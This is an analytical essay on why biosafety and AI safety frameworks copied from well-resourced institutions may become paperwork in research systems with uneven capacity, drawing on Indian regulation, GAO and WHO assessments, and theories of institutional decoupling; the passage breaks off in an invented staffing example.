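# Why safety frameworks built for well-resourced Western institutions may fail in research systems with uneven governance capacity

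## What is being transferred, and what does it expect of the institution that receives it?

A safety framework is a set of rules, roles and procedures meant to keep research or technology from causing harm. It may be a law, a technical standard, a guideline or a company's own policy. Countries with trained safety staff, working regulators and money for upkeep wrote most of the frameworks that now govern biological laboratories and advanced artificial intelligence. Other countries have since adopted many of them, in whole or in part, for research systems (their laboratories, universities, funders and regulators) where these resources are far more uneven. In such a system, a framework may be complete on paper and still give little protection.

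The India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the fourth of its kind and the first in a developing economy (Keating, 2026, *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India*). On its last day, 20 February 2026, a biosecurity researcher told a panel on AI in science that governance capacity, compliance culture and technical expertise vary widely among Indian institutions. He believed the same was true of many other countries in the global south. Frameworks imported directly from a well-resourced country might therefore fit badly, he said, and become "more performative than functional".

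The transcript in Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026) gives only the panellist's first name, Suryesh. He is very probably Suryesh Kumar Namdeo, a senior research analyst at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The panellist said he had worked in disarmament, and the institute's *Suryesh Kumar Namdeo* page lists biosecurity projects and an earlier post advising on the Biological Weapons Convention at the UN disarmament office in Geneva. He told the audience that he was not an expert on AI safety, and he cited no measurements, so his remark is a practitioner's judgement that needs testing.

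### The frameworks

Biosafety means measures against accidental release of, or exposure to, biological agents. Biosecurity means measures against their loss, theft, misuse or deliberate release, and often against misuse of related knowledge and equipment. Both definitions follow GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a comparison of national rules by the audit office of the US Congress.

The best-known biosafety export is a scale of four biosafety levels (BSL), and many countries use a version of it. BSL-1 is for well-understood agents that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, and staff work at an open bench in coats, gloves and eye protection. BSL-2 is for agents of moderate risk, and staff do any work that could cause splashes or aerosols inside a biological safety cabinet, which is a ventilated enclosure. BSL-3 is for agents that can kill and may travel through the air, and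 staff do all the work inside the cabinet. BSL-4 is for life-threatening agents that have no vaccine or treatment, and its laboratories are airtight, filter their exhaust air and may require full-body suits.

A laboratory has to work out its level rather than read it off a list. According to GAO, the main American manual bases the choice on the agent, the procedures, the likely exposures and what the facility can do. The Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, says that the four levels are the same everywhere but the risk a disease poses varies with the treatments available locally. The scale is therefore easy to adopt, but the institution adopting it needs someone who knows enough to apply it.

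The framework includes people and laws as well as the levels. An institutional biosafety committee reviews and approves a research institution's work with biological hazards. A biosafety officer inspects the laboratories, advises the scientists and reports what goes wrong. National law can make both compulsory. For example, India's Rules of 1989, in the text on the legal database Indian Kanoon, require any institution handling micro-organisms or genetically engineered organisms to set up a committee.

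"Import" only loosely describes how India acquired this system. The Observer Research Foundation finds that the World Health Organization's laboratory manual influenced Indian practice, as did the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the movement of living modified organisms that India joined in 2003. But the 1989 Rules are older than the treaty and contain features of India's own, including a government nominee on every committee. Countries more often adopt the design of a framework than its text.

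AI frameworks are newer and fall into three main kinds. In a frontier safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a developer of the most capable models commits to testing them for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards if it finds any. Voluntary risk-management standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, set out how any organisation can identify, measure and reduce the risks of the systems it builds or uses. Statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act, make some of these practices legal duties with penalties.

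A country that adopts a biosafety rule can apply it to its own laboratories. But Namdeo describes countries of the global south as largely users and importers of AI, and the companies bound by frontier AI policies are usually based elsewhere. Biosafety and AI frameworks also overlap in the laboratory. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that AI may lead more under-resourced laboratories without biosafety capacity to work with dangerous materials.

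### Capacity, culture and expertise

GAO names three steps beyond having the right documents: adherence to them, "a workforce culture of compliance" and enforcement. Namdeo's three terms describe much the same things, and are worth distinguishing because an institution can be strong in two and weak in the third.

Governance capacity is the staff, money, authority and routines that an institution or state needs to carry out its own rules. A virology department may have scientists who know their pathogens and report their mistakes, but if the university's safety office has only one part-time post and no authority to close a room, nobody can act on those reports.

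The same gap can exist at the level of a state. The Asia Centre for Health Security's *Third Roundtable Report* (2026) describes a simulation exercise held in Bengaluru in July 2025 for senior people from government, defence, health and science. The organisers gave them a fictional scenario in which laboratories in the region were doing gain-of-function work, which alters viruses to make them more transmissible or more virulent. The participants did not know whether India keeps a database of laboratories that do such research. Some thought the country's accreditation and monitoring of laboratories worked well, while others called the methods outdated and incomplete. The group never discussed who audits these laboratories now. A one-day exercise cannot prove that no system exists, and Namdeo is a former fellow of the centre, so the report is not wholly independent support for his view. Still,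 senior people with good reason to know disagreed about whether the monitoring worked.

Compliance culture is the set of shared habits that decide whether people follow rules, report mistakes and raise concerns when nobody is checking. A laboratory may have trained staff, a budget and a competent officer and still not hear about its own accidents. According to the Observer Research Foundation, India's laboratories, across all four biosafety levels, have only two reported cases of laboratory-acquired infection. The think tank suspects this reflects mistrust of the reporting system more than good practice, because reporting is difficult and staff often delay it for fear of a reprimand. The number alone cannot settle which explanation is right, since the count would be low whether laboratories were very safe or staff were very afraid to report.

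Technical expertise is the specialist knowledge needed to judge a hazard and to tell whether a safeguard works. Most scientists, Namdeo said on the summit panel, do not realise that what they type into ChatGPT, or get out of a biodesign tool (an AI model that predicts or designs biological molecules, sequences or organisms), could be harmful (Digital Watch transcript). In Namdeo's view, which is again an impression and not a survey result, they have some grasp of the privacy problem but much less of the safety problem. An institute whose scientists lack this expertise could have a funded safety office and scrupulous staff, and its committee would still approve a risky computational project because no member saw the risk.

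A remedy for one weakness may not help with another. For example, appointing a second safety officer will not make a technician less afraid of the head of department.

### One rule, followed through

Nearly every biosafety framework requires an independent committee to review risky projects before they start. To work, the committee needs, at a minimum, reviewers who understand the hazard, independence from the applicant, paid time, the power to refuse projects, follow-up inspections and the backing of a regulator.

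Two official texts show how much of this can be written into a framework. The US text is NIH (2024), the guidelines on engineered genetic material that the National Institutes of Health, a federal funder of medical research, imposes on every institution that takes its money for such work. The Indian text is the Department of Biotechnology's *Handbook for Institutional Biosafety Committees (IBSCs)* (2020). The main provisions of the two texts compare as follows.

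| What the review needs | United States (NIH) | India (Department of Biotechnology) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the hazard | At least five members with joint expertise in the technology and its risks | Scientists from inside and outside the institution, plus a medically qualified biosafety officer |
| Independence | Two members with no other tie to the institution; nobody reviews a project they work on or profit from | An outside expert whom the government nominates; members with a conflict of interest leave the discussion |
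| Power to refuse | For most riskier work, no start before the committee approves | Majority vote, plus the consent of the government nominee |
| Follow-up | Periodic review by the committee, periodic inspection by the safety officer | Inspection with checklists; extra attention to BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories |
| A regulator | Accidents and violations reported to NIH within 30 days | Compulsory registration and annual reports; the nominee reports an accidental release within 48 hours |

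On paper, the Indian arrangement is at least as strict as the American one. According to the Department of Biotechnology's *Biosafety Regulation* page, Indian state committees can also inspect and punish, and a national committee certifies BSL-3 facilities. The differences begin with what an institution must already have for these provisions to work.

Expertise is the clearest example. A large university can fill the committee's seats from several departments and still have other staff who know the applicant's organism. When one of a small college's two molecular biologists applies, the committee can draw only on the other for that expertise. Both texts allow the committee to call in outside consultants, but this helps only if the college can reach some who have the time.

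Independence is hard to write into a rule. In India, the head of the organisation, or a senior person the head designates, chairs the committee. This gives the committee the authority to stop a project, but it also leaves the decision to the person who answers for the institution's income and reputation. The institution proposes three candidates for the government nominee, preferably from nearby, though the department may choose someone else. In a small field, a nearby expert may well be a collaborator, or may need the same favour next year. The American design has its own weakness, because the institution sets up the committee and answers for its effectiveness.

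The committee also needs its members' time. India requires at least two meetings a year, or one every quarter where the work involves the more dangerous organisms, and no meeting can go ahead without the chair, the secretary, the biosafety officer and the nominee. This is a sensible safeguard at a well-staffed institute, but elsewhere one absence can delay a project for months, which adds to the pressure to sign the papers and get on with the work. Members also have to read the applications properly, and if nobody pays them for that time, they will do it in the evenings or not at all.

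American biosafety committees are short of resources too. According to the CITI Program, a provider of research-compliance training, NIH wants them to receive resources comparable to those of the boards that review research on human subjects, which implies that they currently receive less.

A committee's power to refuse an application means little if refusal ends a colleague's grant and management will not back the committee. Inspection matters because an application describes what a scientist intends to do, and only a visit shows what the laboratory does. A checklist can record that a safety cabinet is present, but checking whether its airflow still protects the user requires an instrument and a person trained to use it. Reporting to the regulator within 48 hours helps only if someone there reads the report and can send an inspector.

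Most of these needs come one after another, so small weaknesses compound. If, for illustration, an institution had a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of the six needs, independently of the others, it would meet all six about 74 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, the figure falls to about 26 per cent. In practice, an institution that is strong on one need tends to be strong on the others, and a committee that lacks one element may still catch some bad projects. But the example shows how institutions that differ modestly on every point can differ greatly in the protection they get from the same rule.

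A committee that never understood the project can produce the same signed attendance sheet and recorded approval as one that debated it at length. This is performative compliance, which means meeting the visible requirements of a rule without producing the protection it was written for. Development researchers use a related term, isomorphic mimicry, for organisations copying the outward form of a successful one without its function.

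Even keeping the rules up to date takes staff. In August 2026, NIH proposed extending its guidelines to all biohazards and easing the requirements for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*). NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) lists compulsory templates for committee minutes and accident reports among the proposed changes. The comment period closed on 19 October. A country that modelled its rules on the 2024 version may soon have to decide whether to adopt the changes, and will need people who can judge which ones suit its own laboratories.

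### The claim in exact terms

Namdeo claimed only that frameworks imported directly, without adaptation, "might" become performative "to some extent". His claim doesn't cover a framework that a country has reworked for its own institutions, or an imported rule in an institute that has everything the rule needs. He said that India has such institutes.

Namdeo's complaint is about the match between what a rule requires and what the institution can supply. He did not argue that the rules are bad. A working safety cabinet protects a technician from tuberculosis in Pune as it does in Atlanta. Nor does his complaint support the idea that people in poorer laboratories need less protection. He also asked for safeguards in proportion to risk and for more domestic capacity to evaluate AI.

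"Western" is an imprecise term here. Namdeo's phrase covered any developed country, so "well-resourced" is closer to what he meant. GAO compared the public biosafety and biosecurity documents of ten G20 members with ten key components of the American ones. India's documents were comparable on seven components and somewhat comparable on the other three. The United Kingdom's were also comparable on seven, Australia's on four and Japan's on none. GAO looked only at published documents and did not examine how any country carries them out, so the results don't show that Japanese laboratories are unsafe. They do show that similarity to the American documents is a poor guide to whether a country is Western or rich.

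If India's rules already resemble the American ones this closely, missing rules cannot be the main reason for any large difference in protection between the two countries, and the institutions that apply the rules are the place to look. Namdeo would be wrong if well-resourced institutions had just as wide a gap between their written rules and their practice, because then poor fit would not be the cause. He would be partly wrong if institutions that adopt a demanding rule tend to become able to follow it over time.

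## How uneven is governance capacity, between countries and within them?

Rules are the easiest part of a safety system to compare, because governments publish them. GAO compared ten G20 members with the United States on ten components, including risk assessment, staff training and inventory management. It rated a component as comparable if a country's documents covered all or most of it, somewhat comparable if they covered part of it, and not comparable if they left it out. GAO used the same scale for the extra precautions that the United States applies to high-risk agents, such as Ebola virus, and to research open to misuse. These precautions fall under nine of the ten components. Each cell below gives the number of comparable, somewhat comparable and not comparable components, in that order.

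| G20 member | All agents and research (10 components) | High-risk agents and research (9 components) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 2 / 0 |
| European Union | 9 / 1 / 0 | 3 / 5 / 1 |
| China | 7 / 3 / 0 | 6 / 3 / 0 |
| India | 7 / 3 / 0 | 3 / 5 / 1 |
| Mexico | 7 / 3 / 0 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| United Kingdom | 7 / 1 / 2 | 4 / 3 / 2 |
| Australia | 4 / 6 / 0 | 6 / 1 / 2 |
| South Africa | 4 / 3 / 3 | 3 / 1 / 5 |
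| African Union | 1 / 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 0 |
| Japan | 0 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 2 / 6 |

India and Mexico have the same totals as China for ordinary work, and fewer gaps than the United Kingdom, where GAO found no comparable documents on biosecurity programmes or inventory management. For high-risk work, India's totals equal the European Union's. The African Union, a body of 55 states, has no outright gaps in its documents on high-risk work, while the United Kingdom has two. This does not mean that the average African laboratory handles Ebola virus more safely than a British one. The African Union's documents are guidance for its members, and the totals do not measure how far the biosafety strategy of its health agency, Africa CDC, has reached their laboratories.

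Japan's count is zero because GAO left out any document that covered only some kinds of biological work, and Japan's national rules on containment apply only to genetically modified organisms. Japanese officials told GAO that research institutes generally take those rules into account for other agents. The University of Tokyo and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology also publish their own safety manuals, which GAO did not count because they are not government documents.

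GAO's analysts did not assess implementation, separate requirements from recommendations, or judge whether the American approach was better. Even in the United States, the main biosafety manual is only advisory. India never responded when GAO asked it to check GAO's list of Indian documents and its findings, so an omission in the Indian ratings could have gone uncorrected. Such a comparison can show that a country has not published a rule, but it cannot show whether laboratories follow the published ones.

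GAO found that India's documents on high-risk work do not mention submitting a laboratory's biosafety plan to national authorities and do not require progress reports on certain risky projects. Both measures would give a regulator work to do after a project has begun.

### Measures closer to practice

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a review that goes beyond documents. Outside experts and a country's own officials assess how well the country can prevent, detect and respond to public health threats. Participation is voluntary. According to *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security*, the current edition of the JEE, from June 2022, has 56 indicators in 19 technical areas.

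On WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* page, updated in May 2025, biosafety and biosecurity has the lowest average score of the 19 areas, at 40 per cent. Immunisation averages 69 per cent and disease surveillance 64 per cent. The countries evaluated had volunteered, so these averages may not hold for the rest of the world.

In October 2017 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, reviewed the 39 JEE reports then public. NTI's *WHO Data Demonstrates Weaknesses in Biosecurity and Biosafety Systems Worldwide* found that 74 per cent of the countries had limited or no capacity for a national biosafety and biosecurity system, while about a quarter had a system that was at least partly developed. It also found that 64 per cent had limited or no capacity for training and safe practice. The 2017 and 2025 figures do not show a trend, because WHO has revised the evaluation twice since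 the first edition and different countries have taken part.

NTI also added up the foreign aid for this work. Members of an international partnership against weapons of mass destruction reported about $370 million of projects on biosecurity, biosafety and bioterrorism in 2016. The United States accounted for 66 per cent of that, and four donors for 94 per cent. A US budget decision can therefore change how many trained people a laboratory has in countries that rely on such aid.

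The Global Health Security Index scores nearly every country, including those that have never had a JEE. NTI developed it with Johns Hopkins University and the research arm of *The Economist*'s publisher. The index's account of its 2026 results for Africa, *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared*, describes biosecurity and biosafety as "critically low", even though health security in general has improved.

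A national score cannot show how laboratories in the same country differ, so measuring this requires visiting them. In November 2023 a team led from the University of Abomey-Calavi used standard international checklists to survey 96 laboratories, all but three of them biomedical, in Benin, which scored 25.4 per cent on the 2021 index. KeAi's *Adherence to biosafety and biosecurity protocols* (2026) reports that the team rated 42 per cent of the laboratories as very high risk, 38 per cent as high risk, 15 per cent as moderate risk and 5 per cent as low risk. Most had no dedicated biosafety officer and no standard operating manual. On average, the biomedical laboratories met international standards in only two areas, the layout of the premises and disinfection and waste disposal. Yet the laboratories stored dangerous pathogens, including hepatitis viruses, tuberculosis bacteria and, at the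 extreme, Ebola and Lassa viruses.

These ratings come from checklists, so they measure missing safeguards, not how often people fell ill. They fit the low national score, but they also show about 19 laboratories at moderate or low risk, even though most laboratories in Benin were in a poor state. A regulator who judged every laboratory by the national score would misjudge those 19, and one who wrote rules with the best five in mind would misjudge nearly all the others.

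### Readiness for AI

In AI the evidence is newer and comes mostly from documents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of the most capable AI systems. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers at Chinese institutions wrote most of the report, with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge. They used public information up to the end of August 2026 to check 130 yes-or-no facts about each country, grouped the facts into 22 indicators, and placed the country in one of five tiers for each indicator. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

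About two thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws, policies and ethical rules. Fewer than 40 per cent had them for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and safety audits. About a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth for controls on how developers deploy their systems.

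The criteria for the tiers help explain the drop. A country can reach the second tier on standards by having a national AI standard, taking part in the international committee that writes such standards, and publishing a work plan. A word-for-word copy of an international standard counts as a national one. To reach the same tier on red teaming and audits, a country needs a domestic institution that has tested a complete AI system and published the results. So a smaller share of countries qualifies when the criteria require skilled work rather than the adoption of a text. Risk monitoring is an exception, because it takes continuing effort and about two thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for it.

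Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income and eight are upper-middle-income. Only three, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, are lower-middle- or low-income. These three had about the same overall readiness as the upper-middle-income group, which includes China and Brazil. Both groups were well below the high-income group. The World Internet Conference report concludes that income is associated with readiness but does not fully explain the differences, since countries with similar overall readiness had different strengths.

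In a group of three countries, a change in one moves the group's result by a third. India, with its large software industry, is also a poor stand-in for low-income countries in general. The researchers considered the availability of public information when choosing the sample, which probably excluded the countries with the least to report. They also counted European Union law separately for France, Germany and Italy, so a single statute raises the results of three of the 13 high-income countries. For these reasons, the assessment is weakest on the countries that matter most to Namdeo's argument.

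It is also limited because one capable institute or company can be enough to earn its country a mark for published test results. A high tier may therefore describe a country's best institution, while hundreds of its universities might have nobody who could repeat the test.

### Inside India

India's highest-containment laboratories are concentrated in national institutions. The Observer Research Foundation used open sources to list ten institutions that host BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories. Nine are national research institutes, central universities or other centrally funded bodies, such as the National Institute of Virology in Pune and the Indian Institute of Science. The tenth is a state medical college in Shahjahanpur, Uttar Pradesh. The list may well be incomplete, but it suggests that funding for high containment has gone mostly to national institutions.

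Outside scrutiny is concentrated in the same places. In India, the Department of Biotechnology or a laboratory's own ministry must certify every BSL-3 facility, according to *A framework for evaluating biosafety and biosecurity in national network*. For BSL-2 laboratories, Sharma's *Biological Risks in India* (2020) found that the country had no accredited agency, public or private, that could certify compliance. She added that these laboratories sometimes work with high-risk pathogens, and she recommended making certification compulsory. Ordinary teaching and diagnostic laboratories are more likely to be BSL-2 than BSL-3, so the institutions with the fewest safety staff may also be the ones that outsiders check least. India may have acquired certifiers since 2020.

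Certification by a laboratory's own ministry can also create a conflict of interest, because the ministry that decides whether the laboratory is safe to operate may be the one that runs it and needs its results.

Capacity also varies between the states. India's rules provide for state committees that can inspect and punish, and district committees that monitor sites. Sharma reports that Andhra Pradesh had neither when the national committee for commercial releases approved genetically modified cotton for the state. State bodies also had no meeting schedule, which sometimes delayed approvals. The Observer Research Foundation describes a seed company in Gujarat that registered a modified cotton variety with the state but never sought biosafety approval from New Delhi. The case came to light in 2001, after bollworm, a caterpillar, had damaged most of the state's cotton. These examples concern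 crops rather than laboratories, but they involve the same 1989 Rules and state committees.

No single authority oversees the whole system. The science and environment ministries administer the biosafety rules, but many researchers work in laboratories that the health and agriculture ministries support. Sharma argues that this makes the rules hard to apply across the country. A 2013 bill would have created a single biotechnology regulator, but it lapsed.

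Meanwhile, the national government has handed more decisions to institutions. The Department of Biotechnology's *Data Monitoring, OOMF, DBT Annual Report and Monthly Reporting* page lists "decentralized regulatory powers" for institutional biosafety committees among the reforms in its 2020 handbook. This may suit an institute whose committee understands the work and has time to review it, since approvals no longer have to wait for New Delhi, but it removes a second review at weaker institutions.

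An undated form for these committees' annual report, Venture Center's *Annual Report of the Institutional Biosafety Committee to RCGM*, covers the committee's composition, the number and dates of its meetings, and whether it has sent the minutes to the national review committee. The government could not tell from the answers how carefully the committee reviews projects. The national review committee also sends teams to monitor projects, and a good team could find out. Sharma recommended adding surprise inspections.

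This evidence supports Namdeo's claim that capacity varies across Indian institutions, but it does not show by how much. Sharma relied on interviews, workshops and published literature, and did not count officers, working committees or inspections by type of institution. A list of institutions with BSL-3 labs does not show how well staff run those labs. The most useful missing figure would be the share of committees with a trained biosafety officer and a recent inspection, at national institutes compared with state universities and private colleges.

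### "Western" or "well-resourced"?

American institutions differ in similar ways. David Gillum, who works in research compliance at the University of Nevada, Reno, has surveyed and interviewed biosafety officers and scientists across the country. In *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences* (2025), he reports large differences in how institutions interpret federal requirements and in their capacity to comply. He says successive policies have had uneven effects across well-resourced and under-resourced institutions, and across privately and federally funded research. In some cases they restricted research needlessly, and in others they failed to deal with credible hazards.

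In May 2024 the US government issued a new policy on research that could create or enhance dangerous pathogens, to take effect a year later. Gillum's article describes how some institutions prepared by reviewing their whole research inventory, rewriting their protocols and even converting laboratories to higher containment. The White House then withdrew the policy one day before it was due to start. A university with a single safety officer could hardly have made these preparations or absorbed the cost when the policy was withdrawn. The article is an opinion piece that argues for more flexible oversight, and it gives no staffing figures, so it shows that American institutions differ in capacity but not by how much.

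Biosafety practice is also uneven among Europe's specialist laboratories. *State of the art in biosafety at the European National Reference Laboratories* covers 31 laboratories that their governments have designated to test for diseases such as BSE (mad cow disease). All of them had procedures for safe waste management, but compliance on risk assessment, staff training and laboratory procedures ranged from 45.5 to 100 per cent, depending on the item and biosafety level. BSL-3 laboratories did slightly better than BSL-2 laboratories in most cases.

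*Analysis of compliance issues and influencing factors* reports inspection results for 73 institutions with BSL-2 laboratories in the Chinese city of Lishui. Sixty-six per cent of the institutions had satisfactory system documents and 52 per cent had satisfactory biosafety labels, while 89 per cent of their 128 laboratories met the requirements for operating safety cabinets. The paperwork was in worse shape than the practice at the bench, the reverse of the performative compliance that Namdeo fears. An audit based only on documents would therefore have underrated these laboratories.

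"Western" is a poor description of the well-resourced group in this evidence. The high-income group in the AI assessment includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the under-resourced institutions Gillum discusses are American. "Well-resourced" is a better term only if it refers to institutions rather than whole countries. The Indian Institute of Science, which has its own BSL-3 laboratory, probably has more in common with a large American research university than with a small state college in India.

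But the European results also fit poorly with Namdeo's argument, which depends on rich institutions following their rules better than poor ones do. Some national reference laboratories lacked expected safeguards, even though these laboratories are not poor. The surveys cannot settle whether richer institutions comply better, because the teams in Benin, Europe and Lishui used different checklists and studied different kinds of laboratory, so a score of 45.5 per cent in one survey cannot be compared with a rating of "very high risk" in another.

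### How far to trust the scores

National indices can show that a country has policies and programmes without showing how many people they reach. Researchers have studied this weakness most closely in cybersecurity. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines a model that assessors have used more than 120 times, in over 85 countries. The assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, then score the maturity of the country's institutions. A country can score well on public awareness for running a national campaign, however few people it reached. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, but the paper describes domestic workers there who may not know that a camera in the living room is sending pictures to somebody's phone.

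Their subject is households, but the same reasoning applies to laboratories. The easiest people for an assessor to ask are officials in the capital, who are among the furthest from laboratory work. A ministry can truthfully say that every institution must have a biosafety committee, and the assessor can record a mature system, while a technician in a district hospital has never heard of the committee.

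Indexes of AI readiness also disagree. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven leading ones in which the average correlation was only 33 to 47 per cent, so a government that wanted to look ready could choose the index that favoured it. According to the comparison, the indexes disagree partly because national scores hide large differences within countries.

Indices may agree because they share data. The Global Health Security Index draws on JEE reports where they exist, so low biosafety scores on both are not independent findings. Between the 2019 and 2021 editions, 21 more countries published a JEE, and according to the GHS Index, all of them rose in score, rank or both. The evaluations may have prompted real improvements, or the published reports may have given the index's researchers evidence of capacities that already existed. In the second case, some of the increase came from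 disclosure rather than from better capacity.

Counting posts has similar problems, though the evidence is mixed. *Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program* followed people from 22 countries, most of them African, who took a biosafety course between 2008 and 2014. Before the course, laboratories with a biosafety officer reported 50 per cent of the safe practices on a list, barely more than the 46 per cent reported by those without one. The gap was wider for safety committees. Laboratories that already had a committee reported 70 per cent of the practices before the course and 90 per cent afterwards. Those that set one up after the course went from 27 to 82 per cent, and those that never had one went from 30 to 63 per cent.

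An index of these laboratories would thus have picked up something real by counting committees, but very little by counting officers. However, the groups were small, with only nine respondents from laboratories that never had a committee, and everyone was reporting on their own workplace. Managers who care about safety are also more likely to set up a committee, so the committee may be more a sign of good practice than its cause.

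Laboratories tend to overrate themselves when they assess their own biosafety. In Thailand, government veterinary centres put forward 33 laboratory rooms for BSL-2 certification, and in March 2019 assessors using the criteria of the main American manual passed 16 of them. *Biosafety and Biosecurity Challenges Facing Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratories in Lower-Middle Income Countries* reports that some of the other rooms needed only minor corrections, while many facilities needed major changes to their buildings, workflow and practices. Some centres may have applied to find out what was wrong, but the result still suggests caution about the proposed checklist that India's BSL-3 laboratories would use to assess themselves between certifications. The checklist could help an honest laboratory find faults early, but it could not replace a visit from outside assessors.

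The strictest test of a capacity score is whether it predicts harm. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* compared 96 countries' Joint External Evaluation scores from 2016 to 2019 with their later mortality from infectious diseases. The scores predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly, although higher scores were associated with lower mortality from other infectious diseases. Neither outcome has much to do with laboratories. A biosafety score should predict laboratory accidents, but this is difficult to test while staff are afraid to report them, because the countries with the best reporting would appear to have the most dangerous laboratories.

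## How does an imported rule turn into paperwork?

A research institution may adopt a safety framework to reduce accidents, or to obtain something that requires one, such as a grant, a licence or a foreign partner. A written policy and a list of committee members may be enough to win the grant, but preventing accidents takes staff time, knowledge and a willingness to stop a colleague's work. Sociologists have studied how organisations achieve one of these purposes without the other since the 1970s, and economists and development researchers have since taken up the question, mostly in schools, ministries, companies and courts.

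### The rewards for looking right

In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) describe two ways a public organisation can earn the trust that keeps it funded. It can show good results, or it can resemble organisations that get good results elsewhere, which is usually quicker. They call relying on resemblance isomorphic mimicry. Donors unintentionally encourage it because they can easily count the training sessions they paid for and the reforms a ministry has begun, and both look good at the end of the year even if the service has not improved. Staff in an organisation that relies on resemblance have little reason to try anything new, so they follow the rules and do no more.

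One of their examples is Mozambique, which passed new public finance laws and installed a modern information system. It scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on a scorecard designed by donors. But its indicators for changes in form averaged a B, while those for implementation averaged a C, so the reform had gone further on paper than in practice. Officials in the ministries complained that the system needed management skills they did not have, and that nobody had asked them what they needed. Even so, money moved more efficiently than before.

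In 1996, researchers surveying rural schools in several Indian states found 48 per cent of teachers absent. In 2001 the national government began a large programme of school building, hiring and teacher training, and enrolment rose. When the researchers went back in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 per cent. The programme had improved much of what officials could count from New Delhi, but apparently not teacher attendance.

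Funders are only one source of pressure to copy. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over the organisation, as when NIH makes its biosafety guidelines a condition of funding. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, as when a university that does not know what a good biosafety committee looks like copies a famous university's. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members take the same courses and carry the same procedures from job to job.

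Some of these pressures probably transfer more of a procedure's substance than others. A biosafety officer who learned a procedure in training may also have learned the reason for it, while a university that copies the procedure to satisfy a funder needs only the parts the funder checks.

### Why the gap lasts

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain why managers often neither fix nor drop a policy that is not working. Many of their examples are American schools, hospitals and universities, which gain legitimacy and money by having the departments and procedures that people expect. They list safety departments among the units that organisations value because outsiders do, whether or not anyone can measure what the unit contributes. But general rules fit particular jobs badly, and close inspection would only create a record of how often practice departs from policy.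 So managers inspect lightly, leave the work to professionals and avoid collecting data on results, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Staff and outsiders keep it going by assuming good faith and overlooking anomalies.

Decoupling is most likely where outsiders cannot easily judge what an organisation produces. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can't inspect a high school graduate the way they can inspect a car. Biosafety is an extreme case because its product is the absence of accidents. A laboratory with no accidents this year may have been careful or lucky, and a visitor with one afternoon there will probably look at the documents.

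This theory complicates Namdeo's argument, because if decoupling is normal in American hospitals and universities, neither poverty nor importing is needed to explain it. In American biosecurity, for example, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, was supposed to help institutions assess unfamiliar experiments on request. Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, report that the government asked its advice on only a handful of projects, after the scientists had done the work and were waiting to publish. The duty to help institutions was dropped from the board's charter in 2012.

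Rich and poor institutions may differ more in their informal expertise than in their paperwork. In Meyer and Rowan's account, a decoupled organisation keeps running because its professionals sort out problems informally. A large institute whose committee barely reads the applications may still have several experienced virologists who would notice a dangerous protocol in conversation with colleagues. A small college with an equally inattentive committee may have nobody who would. The gap between rule and practice would be just as wide at the institute, but more dangerous at the college. Meyer and Rowan did not study laboratories, so this inference from their theory would need testing.

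A gap between policy and practice need not involve deceit. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, interviewed 359 people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When they left the response to local managers, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without a plan. A regulator who treats every empty file as fraud will therefore misjudge some disorganised institutions, and may lead them to fill in the file without changing what they do.

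A rule can also fail when everyone follows it. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that demands for accountability and transparency now press organisations to bring their practices into line with their policies. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) credits Bromley and Powell with separating "policy–practice" decoupling, in which people do not carry out the rule, from "means–ends" decoupling, in which they carry it out without achieving its purpose. A laboratory that skips its annual safety training is an example of the first, and one where all the staff attend a lecture in a language that half of them follow poorly is an example of the second.

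Stricter enforcement helps when staff skip useful training, but when the training is useless, it only raises attendance. An importing country may also inherit rules that never did much. Snyder and colleagues point out that American biosafety measures grew mostly out of the experience of individual researchers and institutions rather than systematic study. Many of the basic measures date from the US biological weapons programme, which ended in 1969, and some requirements probably add little safety for their cost. A rich university can absorb a few useless requirements, but at a poor one they take up hours needed for the useful ones.

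### An invented example

Suppose complying with a framework takes 1,600 hours of skilled work a year at an institution with 80 projects, which is roughly one full-time job. University A employs a biosafety officer to do it. University B gives the role to a lecturer, who has 160 hours a year for it on top of teaching. The universities and figures are invented.

| Task | University A: full-time officer | University B: lecturer |
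|---|---|---|
| 80 project reviews | 960 hours (12 each) | 96 hours (1.2 each) |
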